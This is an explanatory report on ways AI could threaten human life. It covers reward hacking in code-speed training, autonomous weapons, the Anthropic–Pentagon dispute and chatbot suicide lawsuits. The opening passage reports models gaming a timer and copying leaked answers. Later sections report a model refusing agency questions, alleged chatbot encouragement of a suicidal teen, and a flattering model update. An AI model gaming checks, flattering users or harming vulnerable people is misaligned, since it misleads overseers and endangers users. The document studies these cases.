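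They repaired the timer so that it waited for every queue. They also dealt with other tricks, such as programs that shrank the problem or reused an earlier answer. After these fixes, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median was 1.42-fold, so the model did learn to do the task once the easier ways of scoring were gone.

The model was doing what the training objective rewarded, which was a low timer reading rather than a fast program. It departed from its makers' purpose, much as the thermostat does with a candle under it. Its learned goal is harder to identify. It may have tended towards low timer readings by any available means, or it may only have acquired a habit of opening extra queues. The variety of tricks suggests the broader goal, but training would have rewarded each trick separately, so a set of unrelated habits could produce the same variety. One test would be to repair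 the timer, tell the model and, without further training, see whether it looks for a new way to get a falsely low reading. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, favours the habit explanation. Having watched coding models search for leaked answers to hard problems, he calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" rather than a sign of intelligence.

*Kevin* (2025) describes similar training and explains why weaker models are prone to this. If a model can't yet write a correct program of its own, its only successful attempts may be the ones that copy the original, so training strengthens copying. A stronger model still rewrote only the easy steps and left the difficult ones unchanged. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another test of fast code for graphics chips, rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total, for gaming the measurement. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models that were supposed to repair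 software looked up the existing repair in the project's records.

Both sides of the wider argument can cite the CUDA-L1 case. The flaw was in a timer that people had written, and they fixed it with a few lines of code. But Li and colleagues say that nobody can anticipate such failures before training begins, and that finding them often takes careful human inspection. Finding this one late did no serious harm because it had produced only misleading numbers.

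### Do language models have arbitrary goals?

Early writers on AI risk expected learned goals to be much stranger than a low timer reading. They held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything. Some treated the goal of a powerful AI system as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which would allow humans to survive. In one version of an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking.

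In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models have turned out differently from the imagined paperclip maximiser. A model that learns by imitating human text will probably end up with roughly human goals, and in conversation most models seem to have them. Models have also become excellent at reasoning without showing any sign of a drive to maximise one thing at all costs. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine such a model counting and recounting paperclips until it had used up the world. They are also sceptical of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

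This is a strong objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw from all conceivable goals. If the goals come from human writing, there is no reason to expect them to be spread evenly over that whole range. The objection is weaker for agents, because most of the evidence for it comes from how models behave in conversation. Human goals are also not especially safe, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, since people can start wars in pursuit of them.

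Salib and Goldstein add a caveat about the later stage of training, which rewards checkable answers. They think this stage may pull models away from the human-like goals learned through imitation. AlphaZero learned board games in much the same way, and such systems can arrive at strategies that people find bizarre. An experiment that Li and colleagues published two months later shows how quickly a checkable reward can change what an ordinary language model does. The model's behavior was hardly alien, though, since human programmers have also gamed benchmarks.

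### Three strengths of opposition

A purpose can be "opposed to human interests" in three senses. It is aimed at harm if it can't be achieved without someone getting hurt. It is indifferent to harm if it can be achieved equally well whether or not anyone gets hurt. It competes with human interests if achieving it uses up something people need.

One way to tell whether a purpose is aimed at harm is to ask whether it could still be achieved if everybody stayed safe. Suppose an army uses a video recommender to send the residents of an enemy city along false evacuation routes into a minefield. If they all arrive safely, the recommender has failed, so its purpose is aimed at harm. Now suppose the phone company's recommender keeps a lorry driver watching until three in the morning. That night's watch time is the same whether he crashes the next day or gets home, though over a longer period the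 company would slightly prefer him alive, since he may watch again. The recommender's purpose doesn't depend on whether he crashes, but it does conflict with his sleep, because he can't watch while he is asleep.

Indifference is often the easiest of the three to correct. The engineers can replace a video that encourages a deadly stunt with an equally gripping one without losing any watch time. They can't stop the system from keeping the driver awake without losing some, so they would have to limit the purpose or find a compromise. If the purpose is to harm people, they can make the system safe for those people only by giving up the purpose.

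Whether an AI system has a hostile purpose does not determine how many people die. Software that controls a dam could drown thousands of people in the villages below even if its purpose has nothing to do with them. A recommender system whose purpose is to harm people may kill no one if nobody watches what it recommends.

Salib and Goldstein think that people and capable AI systems would compete even if the AI systems had decent, human-like goals, because both would need some of the same scarce resources. They don't think this has to end in violence. Each side would have reasons to cooperate and to dominate, and its choice would depend largely on what it expected the other to do. They therefore propose legal changes alongside technical ones, starting with rights for sufficiently capable AI systems to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits. The proposal is most plausible for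 systems with goals stable enough to bargain over, since a model whose apparent beliefs change with the wording of a request would make a poor party to a contract.

### Whose interests count

The lorry driver chose what he watched, so the phone company could say that it served his interests. He might agree at three in the morning but change his mind by seven. People who equate interests with choices will find fewer conflicts between AI and human interests than people who ask what someone would endorse on reflection. This dispute matters less when lives are at stake, because nearly everyone who chooses to stay up too late still wants to avoid a fatal crash.

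One person's safety can depend on another person's death. An air-defence system that shoots down a bomber kills the crew and may save hundreds of people in the city below. Its purpose opposes the crew's interests and serves the residents'. Anyone who calls a weapon's purpose "opposed to human interests" should therefore say which humans they mean. When an army builds an AI system to kill its enemies, that is good evidence that AI can have purposes aimed at harming some people, but it isn't evidence of a purpose opposed to everyone.

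A weapon can still work against the people it was meant to protect. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train the machines on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that would win on points but destroy the country.

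## Weapons built to choose and attack targets

Autonomous weapons are the most literal case of the opposed-purpose argument. When an army builds a drone to find and kill enemy soldiers, nobody has to guess at hidden goals, because its makers intend it to kill. Such weapons select their own targets, and armies are going to use them widely, so AI is a direct threat to life.

One drone choosing its own target over a bridge is enough to show that a direct threat exists, even if the argument's forecast of wide use is wrong. Wide use affects how many people die. The argument still depends on weapons really selecting their own targets, which investigators have found surprisingly hard to confirm on a battlefield.

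### From sensor to attack

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, is a simple example. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 article by the journalist James Vincent that describes how it works. Soldiers fire the Harpy from the ground into an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours while its sensor scans for the radar signals of air-defence systems. When the sensor detects a signal, the Harpy drops onto the source and destroys it.

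The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the pattern that triggers such an attack a "target profile". A profile is a rough description of a type of target, and the Harpy's is a kind of radio signal. The weapon attacks if what its sensors record matches the profile. The people who launch it choose the area and the launch time, but not the particular target or the exact moment of the attack.

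*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that a weapon can choose and attack targets without AI. Vincent notes that on a loose definition even a landmine is a killer robot. AI becomes useful when engineers can't write down a rule for recognizing the target. Nobody knows how to write a rule that picks soldiers out of a video image, for example, so engineers train a program on many pictures instead. Suppose the program scores each figure in view from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a soldier, and the drone attacks any figure that scores at least 0.9. If an officer lowers the threshold to 0.7, the drone will miss fewer soldiers but attack more civilians who resemble them, such as surveyors carrying tripods.

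Weapons that use learned target profiles can make a new kind of mistake. Zak Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Vincent that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, so a weapon like the Harpy wouldn't attack her. But an image-recognition program might mistake her for a soldier.

A remotely piloted drone can carry the same camera and explosives as a weapon that chooses its own targets, but a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. Targeting software such as Israel has used in Gaza lists people or buildings as possible targets, and humans then decide whether to attack. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so that it still arrives if jamming cuts the radio link. The software carries out the pilot's choice, so the threat is mediated by a human decision, unless the drone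 can switch to another target after losing contact.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2021, a report by a United Nations panel of experts first persuaded many journalists that a machine might have killed people on its own. The panel described fighting around Tripoli a year earlier, when Libyan government forces drove back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating fighters and their convoys, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

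The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives at its target and explodes. Its maker advertises that it can recognise vehicles and people using machine learning, but an operator can also fly it manually. The panel did not say which mode it was in during the attacks, or say outright that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Vincent took one sentence about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, which Rešlová also reprints, that sentence directly follows a mention of Haftar's anti-aircraft missile systems and seems to be about those systems.

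Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could operate that way but nobody knew whether it had. He also said that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. So it is not known whether a human approved the attacks in the Libyan case. An autonomous attack may have killed someone, but this has not been proven.

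Better witnesses might not have helped because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is flying it. The best evidence would be in its settings and logs, which armies have little reason to publish.

### Gaza

Israel's targeting software in Gaza is better documented, although it isn't an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four tools. Lavender scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The Gospel lists buildings to attack. Where's Daddy? tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. The fourth estimates how many people have left an area the army has told them to evacuate.

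Based on a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender or a similar system learns from data about people the army already suspects. The software finds features these people share, then looks for them in everyone else. A book by the head of the officer's unit suggests that these features might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, but many people who have never held a weapon also do both during a war.

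The most serious claims come from six Israeli intelligence officers, who told reporters that they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike and often checked only that the target was a man, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. They did this knowing that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Lavender's list reportedly had up to 37,000 people on it at one point, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed officers' claims. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

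Even that could be too low, depending on what the 10% measures. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and the software finds 90% of the fighters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would list 18,000 fighters and 9,800 others, so more than a third of the people on the list would not be fighters.

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Two Israeli academics likewise describe the software as a very preliminary part of targeting.

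Whether Lavender was a direct threat depends on which account is right. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male schoolteacher. Their approval would then be little more than nominal, and the threat would be direct for most of the software's mistakes. If analysts investigated each name, the threat was mediated. Nobody can say how many people died because of the software. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites a UN figure of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed since October 2023, but this covers the whole war, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools.

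People made many of the choices that determined the toll. According to +972 Magazine's sources, senior officers loosened the criteria for whom the army could kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the technology problematic but said the army's use of it depended on "human decisions".

### Ukraine, and how far the weapons have spread

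Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine leave the choice of target to a pilot. Reports conflict on whether any drones there have chosen their own targets. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported in November that people were still remotely controlling the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. In Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Reuters story, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that experts saw no evidence yet of such use.

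Some of this disagreement may be about definitions, because a drone that picks out a tank after its pilot has lost contact is "fully autonomous" under some definitions but not others. There is still no confirmed count of people killed in Ukraine by weapons that selected their own targets. Remotely piloted drones have terrified civilians, who describe being "hunted" on the way to the shops or to school. Those drones are a mediated threat, and the harm they cause is so far much better documented than the harm from autonomous ones.

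The forecast of wide use is still plausible. Armies want weapons that keep their soldiers out of danger and react faster than a person can, as The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* explained at the time of the previous review conference. Jamming gives them another reason, because it can't disable a drone by cutting a radio link the drone doesn't need. The technology is also getting cheaper, and human rights groups fear that terrorists or repressive police forces could program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster.

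In 2021 the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military equipment, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It was worried because militaries were interested in relaxing all four limits. In 2026 the Associated Press reported that drones able to strike independently still hadn't been widely deployed (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times).

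### Could precise weapons save lives?

Some military lawyers and roboticists think autonomous weapons could make war less deadly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, set out their argument in a 2013 report. They say the weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who don't set a very high standard, rather than with a machine that never makes mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the laws of war. Heyns noted that if robots came to obey those laws better than soldiers do, armies might even have a duty to use them.

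Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, applied similar reasoning to the Libyan drone in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). The Kargu-2 explodes close to its target, so it may harm fewer bystanders than long-range artillery. Existing law bans weapons that can't distinguish fighters from civilians, and requires commanders to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nasu argues that a commander can meet these duties by sending the drone only where no civilians are likely to be. He therefore sees no need for a person to approve each attack or for a new treaty.

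This is a good argument if a careful army uses accurate drones where there are no civilians, but the war in Gaza suggests that armies may have other priorities. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than accuracy. +972 Magazine reported that the army dropped unguided bombs on low-ranking targets to save expensive ones. Choosing a target carefully does little to protect the neighbours if the bomb destroys the whole building.

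Speed can also outweigh a gain in precision. If an army kills one bystander per strike instead of two, but carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, it kills 1,000 bystanders instead of 200.

### Unpredictability and blame

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons mainly because their users struggle to predict and limit what the weapons do. A bullet's path is predictable, but someone who launches an autonomous drone may not know when it will attack or who the target will be, which makes it hard to judge whether the attack is lawful.

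The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that machines don't understand signs of injury or surrender as people do, which makes the risk of misidentification "incredibly high". Nasu concedes much of this. Software might detect that a man has dropped his rifle, but not that he is unconscious or bleeding internally, and a man who can't get rid of his weapon may still look like a target. Nasu adds that using a drone known to be unable to spare such people may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which is illegal. Sending the drone only where there are no civilians therefore doesn't protect soldiers who want to surrender.

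The two sides are closer on who should answer for mistakes. Nasu says commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. Human Rights Watch likewise holds the owners, developers and users of these systems responsible, but complains that nobody can inspect how the software reaches its results. That could make blame very hard to prove. If a drone mistakes a man's crutch for a rifle, the commander can say the tests gave no warning, and the manufacturer can say the army flew it in conditions nobody had tested. Existing law forbids attacking the man, but that doesn't help prove that anyone was reckless.

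Since 2021 the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target people. It wants other autonomous weapons to be supervised by humans and limited in their targets, area and duration of use. These rules would probably allow the Harpy, which attacks radars, but would ban a drone that chooses soldiers on a bridge as its targets.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

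Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

Most members wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. Reuters reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this because they considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, though Russia had not publicly stated its position before the talks. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while the chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. According to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance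 whether it would be binding.

Other accounts name different opponents. In September, Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), also a Reuters story, listed Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, and India among the countries that supported the American preference for guidelines. Advocacy groups told the Associated Press that Russia was responsible for most of the obstruction during the November week.

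In the end, the members gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that they avoided the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it. The decision kept the chair's timetable but left open whether the instrument would be binding, as the three European governments had favoured. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

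Nasu doubts that a treaty would work unless states share an interest in it. The history of landmines suggests this is a little too pessimistic. Countries frustrated by the consensus rule left the UN process and wrote their own ban, the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to set limits by refusing to supply the software. The US military has used Claude, which Anthropic did not build as a weapon, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons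 might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper safeguards didn't exist.

The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" and argued that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military operates. Amodei said it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency production powers to force the company to remove the limits. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei (2026) reported in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter confirming the label arrived on 4 March.

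Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March. In August she ruled it illegal because the Pentagon had used it to punish the company for its criticism. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* quotes her as writing that officials who invoke national security do not get "a blank check" to go after critics. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depended on Anthropic's actions rather than its motives.

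Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

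Both sides said they were worried about deaths. Amodei feared that unreliable software would put soldiers and civilians at risk, while the Pentagon feared that software would stop working when soldiers needed it. Both dangers could arise even if Claude had no purpose opposed to human life. The dispute also doesn't show that Claude has chosen and attacked anyone. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in support of the bombing of Iran, but "in support" could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing targets.

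Anthropic's refusal may change who supplies the Pentagon's software more than how the Pentagon uses it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accept any lawful use, so a less cautious competitor could take the work.

### How far the argument reaches

An autonomous weapon would directly threaten the people it was built to kill even if it were accurate, its engineers understood it completely, and its learned goal matched their intentions exactly. Better training would only make it more dangerous to its targets. Its harmful purpose is enough to create the danger once someone arms and launches it. The public record doesn't yet contain a confirmed death from an autonomous AI attack.

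But the argument draws a conclusion about AI in general from only some AI systems. A hospital program that looks for tumours may recognise images in much the same way as the drone, but the drone's purpose is no evidence that the hospital program has a purpose opposed to its patients' interests.

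## Products built for profit or to replace people

Civilian products have purposes too, and some people think that these also conflict with human interests. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies build AI to hold people's attention and to replace workers.
2. These aims conflict with the interests of users and workers.
3. The conflict can cost lives.

This argument holds even if nobody wants anyone to die. A mine owner who puts saving money on roof supports ahead of safety may cause miners' deaths, even though he doesn't want the roof to fall in.

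### Holding attention

Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, argues in Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* that companies use machine learning to work out what is most likely to change each person's behaviour. They mostly want people to use the product more, which gives them more data and better predictions. In his main example, he writes that Facebook looked for the ideal amount of provocative content to keep people on the platform longer, and that bullying and hate speech flourished. He adds that a UN report called Facebook a "useful instrument" for spreading hate during an attempted genocide in Myanmar.

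Jones thinks that AI could benefit everyone if its owners used it more ethically. His essay therefore supports the first two premises, but its conclusion is closer to the design-and-deployment view. It is an opinion piece with evidence mostly from social media. Families have taken similar complaints to court. In June 2026 YouTube settled with a 15-year-old in Florida who accused it of harming children's mental health, as Mion (2026) reported in *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction*. Companies settle for many reasons, so the settlement doesn't show that the accusation was true.

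A company that sells a chatbot by subscription has less reason to hold users' attention than a video site that sells advertising. The company pays for the computing behind every answer, so a subscriber who talks all night for a flat fee costs it more than one who asks three questions a week. But heavy users are probably less likely to cancel, and their conversations can help train the next model.

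### Replacing workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Since the company's mission is to see that AGI is built and turns out well, critics can read the definition as a plan to replace most workers.

But the definition in OpenAI's charter only describes what the systems could do. A program that outperforms a translator might not replace her, because it might cost more than she does or her clients might want a person who can answer for a contract. The same sentence of the charter commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit "all of humanity". In a separate statement, OpenAI writes that AI "should work for people" and help them pursue their own goals. The company has begun to talk less about AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

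A company can promise to benefit humanity and still be in conflict with workers. A translator could lose her living while cheaper translations make everyone else slightly better off. If the company sells a program as a substitute for her, the program's success depends on her losing the work.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) accuses companies of a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. Its site lists 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories want controllable AI tools that increase what people can do, and don't oppose AI as such. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade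 union federation, supported the declaration's spirit but warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable.

The many signatures from rival political camps show that the worry is widespread, but they are poor evidence of what companies intend. The declaration also doesn't identify anyone who died because AI took a job. Unemployment can damage health, but a death that followed years of layoffs across an industry would be a structural harm rather than a direct one.

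### People who want AI to succeed humanity

The declaration also mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized the symposium.

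These "AI successionists" believe that consciousness and moral value matter whether they occur in a brain or a machine. They think AI might one day have far more of both than humans do, and could spread them across the universe. They conclude that it would be wrong to hold such AI back or even to align it with human values, and that people should hand over the world to it even if humans then die out.

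If AI can't be conscious, the successors would have none of the experiences that successionists value, and humanity would have died out for nothing. Even if AI can be conscious, humanity would have no duty to die out for it, just as a patient whose life is duller than his neighbour's has no duty to give her his heart. Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". A conscious AI would be someone too, so people might owe it decent treatment.

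Successionists have some connections to the AI industry. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, and a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter he could accept human extinction, because models trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. That is alarming given his job, but it shows what he hopes for, and his work may be unrelated to it. Vox doesn't report that any company trains its products to bring about human extinction.

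### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The evidence that civilian AI can lead to deaths comes mainly from lawsuits over chatbots. Character.AI is an app whose users chat with characters such as celebrities, fictional people and supposed therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology.

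Garcia's allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The court assumed they were true to decide whether the case could continue, so it didn't find that any of them were true. Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human by having them stammer, appear to be typing, and often insist they were real people. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages or let them block indecent content. She also alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data to train its models.

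By his mother's account, he was addicted to the app within a few months. He quit his basketball team and came to believe he was in love with one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In his last messages, he wrote that he could "come home" to the character, and the program urged him to. That exchange didn't mention suicide, but Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported his mother's claim that he had earlier expressed thoughts of self-harm and that the platform didn't respond adequately.

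The companies answered that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, that product-liability law doesn't cover the app because it is a service, and that they had no legal duty to prevent his suicide. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

In May 2025 the court let most of the case continue. It was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. It treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the chats. It also held that she had sufficiently alleged that the companies had a duty, because they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. It dismissed her claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

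In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes the court for giving the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis." Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's could give families false hope about how such cases will end.

In January 2026 the parties agreed "in principle" to settle her case, on undisclosed terms that still needed a court's approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. No jury ever heard the case. Character.AI was bankrupt in October 2026, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

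### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, which remembered personal details, imitated empathy, agreed with him too readily and kept conversations going.

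Their best evidence of design is OpenAI's written instructions for how its models should behave. The complaint quotes three versions:

| Date | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources, but don't change or quit the conversation |
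| February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm; take extra care in risky situations; still never change or quit the conversation |

The Raines say that OpenAI gave up a clear refusal so that people would keep talking. They allege that their son's daily use rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025.

The quoted instructions only partly support this. The 2022 rule banned content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The family's lawyers claim this ruled out any discussion of suicidal feelings, which isn't obviously right. OpenAI could also have had a reason other than profit for keeping the conversation going, since a frightened teenager who gets only "I can't answer that" may feel dismissed.

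The instruction never to quit is much harder to defend if the model becomes less safe as a conversation gets longer. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis hotlines but that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The two tests may have used different questions, so length might not explain the whole drop.

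Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the teenager's death and blames his "misuse" of it. OpenAI's terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of medication had made him worse. The full chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't judge whether the family quoted them fairly. But OpenAI almost certainly foresaw such conversations, since it had written instructions for them.

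In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered this case coordinated with 12 others against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases share "common questions of law and fact", so one court can handle their pre-trial work. A November round-up, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, listed the Raine case without reporting a verdict.

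### OpenAI's figures and the flattering update

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time, so even a rare failure could harm many people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are already in crisis.

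In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update and began to withdraw it within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can make a model more flattering even if nobody intends it.

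The update can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died about two weeks before its release. It does make his parents' complaint about an overly agreeable model more plausible in general, although OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update suggests that the company was willing to accept only so much flattery.

### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

To decide whether a chatbot caused a death, a court has to consider what would have happened without it. Adam Raine might have lived, or he might have died anyway, since he reported having had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11. Sewell Setzer's diagnosis raises the same difficulty, because his illness could have led him to the app, the app could have made him ill, or his illness and his use of the app could have made each other worse.

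Another family describes a boy with no such history. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after three months of increasingly dark philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His parents say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. In other suits, over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI told a court that it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats, as Emily Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

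Some users say that chatbots have kept them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports are worth taking seriously, but the students were judging the effect themselves, and the survey could not include anyone who had died after using the app.

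A fair estimate of whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause would compare similar people who do and don't use them. Lawsuits can't provide that comparison because they are brought only after someone has died. But even if chatbots save lives overall, a company could still be at fault for a particular death, just as a car maker can be at fault for faulty brakes even if its cars have taken many people to hospital.

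### When safety pays

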